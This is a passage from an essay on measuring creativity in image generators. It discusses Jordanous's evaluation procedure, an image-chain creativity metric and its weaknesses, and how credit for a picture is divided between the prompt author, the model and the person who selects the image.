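A magazine choosing an image generator for its covers might decide that a creative cover is unlike its previous covers, conveys the point of the article, and contains a visual idea that the prompt didn't supply. The art editor could compare the images with old covers, ask readers what they think the article is about, and ask designers to list any visual ideas in the images that weren't in the prompt. Writing these standards down would make it obvious that FID against COCO photographs doesn't test any of them.

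A researcher who follows the procedure can still choose a convenient definition, but the choice is visible. For the general definition, Jordanous recommends 14 components of creativity, which she derived from words that occur unusually often in academic writing on the subject. She advises against combining all the results into one number, because developers learn more from a system's separate strengths and weaknesses.

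### Chains of images

Ramaswamy, Chockler and Navaratnarajah, in *Defining and Quantifying Creative Behavior in Popular Image Generators*, evaluate a generator by repeatedly feeding its output back into it. They start with a photograph of food, caption it automatically, and give the photograph and caption to the generator. The new image and its caption become the next input, for up to ten steps.

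Object detectors list what each image contains, and the researchers calculate three measures:

- **Requirement satisfaction** is the share of the chain that passes before the original subject disappears, multiplied by how closely the surviving subject matches the original.
- **Cohesion** is how closely the added objects are related in meaning to the original subject and to each other.
- **Novelty** is the share of objects that are new, in the last image that still contains the subject.

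The combined score is:

creativity = requirement satisfaction × (cohesion + novelty) / 2

An exact copy scores 0 because it adds no objects, which makes its cohesion and novelty both 0. A chain that loses the subject immediately also scores 0. Incoherence gets a milder penalty. For example, if a chain keeps its subject, an apple pie, perfectly and has a novelty of 0.8, it scores 0.66 with a cohesion of 0.52 and 0.40 with a cohesion of 0.

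The researchers made chains from 999 photographs of apple pies, donuts and pizzas. FLUX averaged 0.18 and Kandinsky 2.2 averaged 0.17, which was not a significant difference. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 0.08, partly because its chains lost the subject sooner. Its requirement satisfaction was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for FLUX and 0.70 for Kandinsky.

These low averages may be due as much to the detectors as to the generators. In the paper's two example chains, the detectors missed every added object, so the researchers scored the chains by hand and got 0.45 and 0.60. With no added objects detected, the formula would have given 0 for both.

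The hand-scored chains also show that the measure has little to do with creativity in the usual sense. In one, FLUX turned the pie into a cake and added a plate, cream, crumbs and a fork, which scored 0.8 for novelty. Few people would call a fork beside a cake a new idea. An astronaut beside the cake would also count as one new object but would probably lower the cohesion, so the score can penalise unfamiliar combinations.

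Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, and they accept that their ranking may not match creativity in general. An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Measures of Task-Oriented Creativity in Popular Generative Vision Models* (2025), also tested chains that passed on only the caption. For all three generators, these chains scored higher than chains that passed on both image and caption, so the result depends on the chain's setup as well as on the generator.

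The argument from identical images also applies to the chains. They record a series of products, so two identical chains would get the same score no matter how the generators made them.

### When the products are enough

A researcher who only wants to compare generators could object that meaning, context and process don't matter. If two models receive the same prompts and judges see the images without titles or names, the context is the same for both. A designer deciding which model to pay for may not care how it works.

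Jordanous (2022), in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?*, offers some support for this view ("SOTA" means "state of the art", the best result so far). She argues that the field needs comparisons on shared tasks to track progress, and that "good enough" substitutes for creativity can be useful if researchers remember they are substitutes. Her example is text generation, which advanced quickly while researchers used BLEU, a measure designed for translation. But she wants such comparisons to complement fuller evaluations, and warns that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

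The objection holds for claims such as "illustrators found model A's images more original than model B's for these 50 prompts". It doesn't justify using FID or CLIPScore to measure creativity, because judging products still requires a suitable measure of them.

An image alone does not show whether a model invented what it drew. Two models could draw the same smoke chair, one by reproducing a training image and the other without having encountered anything like it. The images would be equally useful to a designer, but only the second model could have come up with the idea. To tell which model did which, you would need to search the training images.

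Claims that a model is itself creative need still more evidence. Russo cites the philosophers Paul and Stokes, who hold that calling an object creative implicitly refers to how an agent made it. On that view, even a perfect measure of images couldn't establish that a generator was creative. Someone who accepts Ritchie's approach would disagree, and improving image scores won't settle the dispute.

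### Credit for the prompt

When a person asks for "a chair woven from frozen smoke", the person supplies the most original part of the picture. Lichtenberg and Akdag, in *A Creativity Assessment Scale for Text-to-Image Prompting*, cite a survey's claim that novelty and value typically come from the prompt or other input, not from the model. Consistent with this, Rondini and colleagues found that people rated AI pictures more creative when the pictures were based on human ideas.

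Lichtenberg and Akdag developed a scale for rating prompts separately from their images. Eight annotators tried it on 160 prompts by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion users, with three rating each prompt. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for style, 0.53 for the combination of ideas and 0.51 for content. It was only 0.18 for how well the prompt was written, and the annotators had particular trouble judging whether a prompt would work well with a generator.

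Longer prompts tended to get higher creativity scores, while a user's prior use of the service mostly made no difference. The annotators may have been rewarding detail as well as originality, much as the vision-language models seemed to give busy sketches higher scores. With so few annotators, all from one university, the scale is still at the pilot stage.

To separate the model's contribution from the prompt author's, researchers can give several models the same plain and inventive prompts. With invented creativity ratings from 1 to 5, the results might be:

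| Model | "A chair" | "A chair woven from frozen smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The inventive prompt raises the rating by 2.0 for model A and 1.2 for model B. Model B leads by 1.0 on the plain prompt, where it has to supply most of the ideas, but by only 0.2 on the inventive prompt, which already contains an idea. If a researcher compared model A's smoke chair with model B's plain chair, model A would appear to lead by 1.0.

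The person who selects the image deserves some credit too. An illustrator who types "a chair", looks through a hundred results and recognises the one worth keeping has contributed something that neither the prompt nor the image shows.
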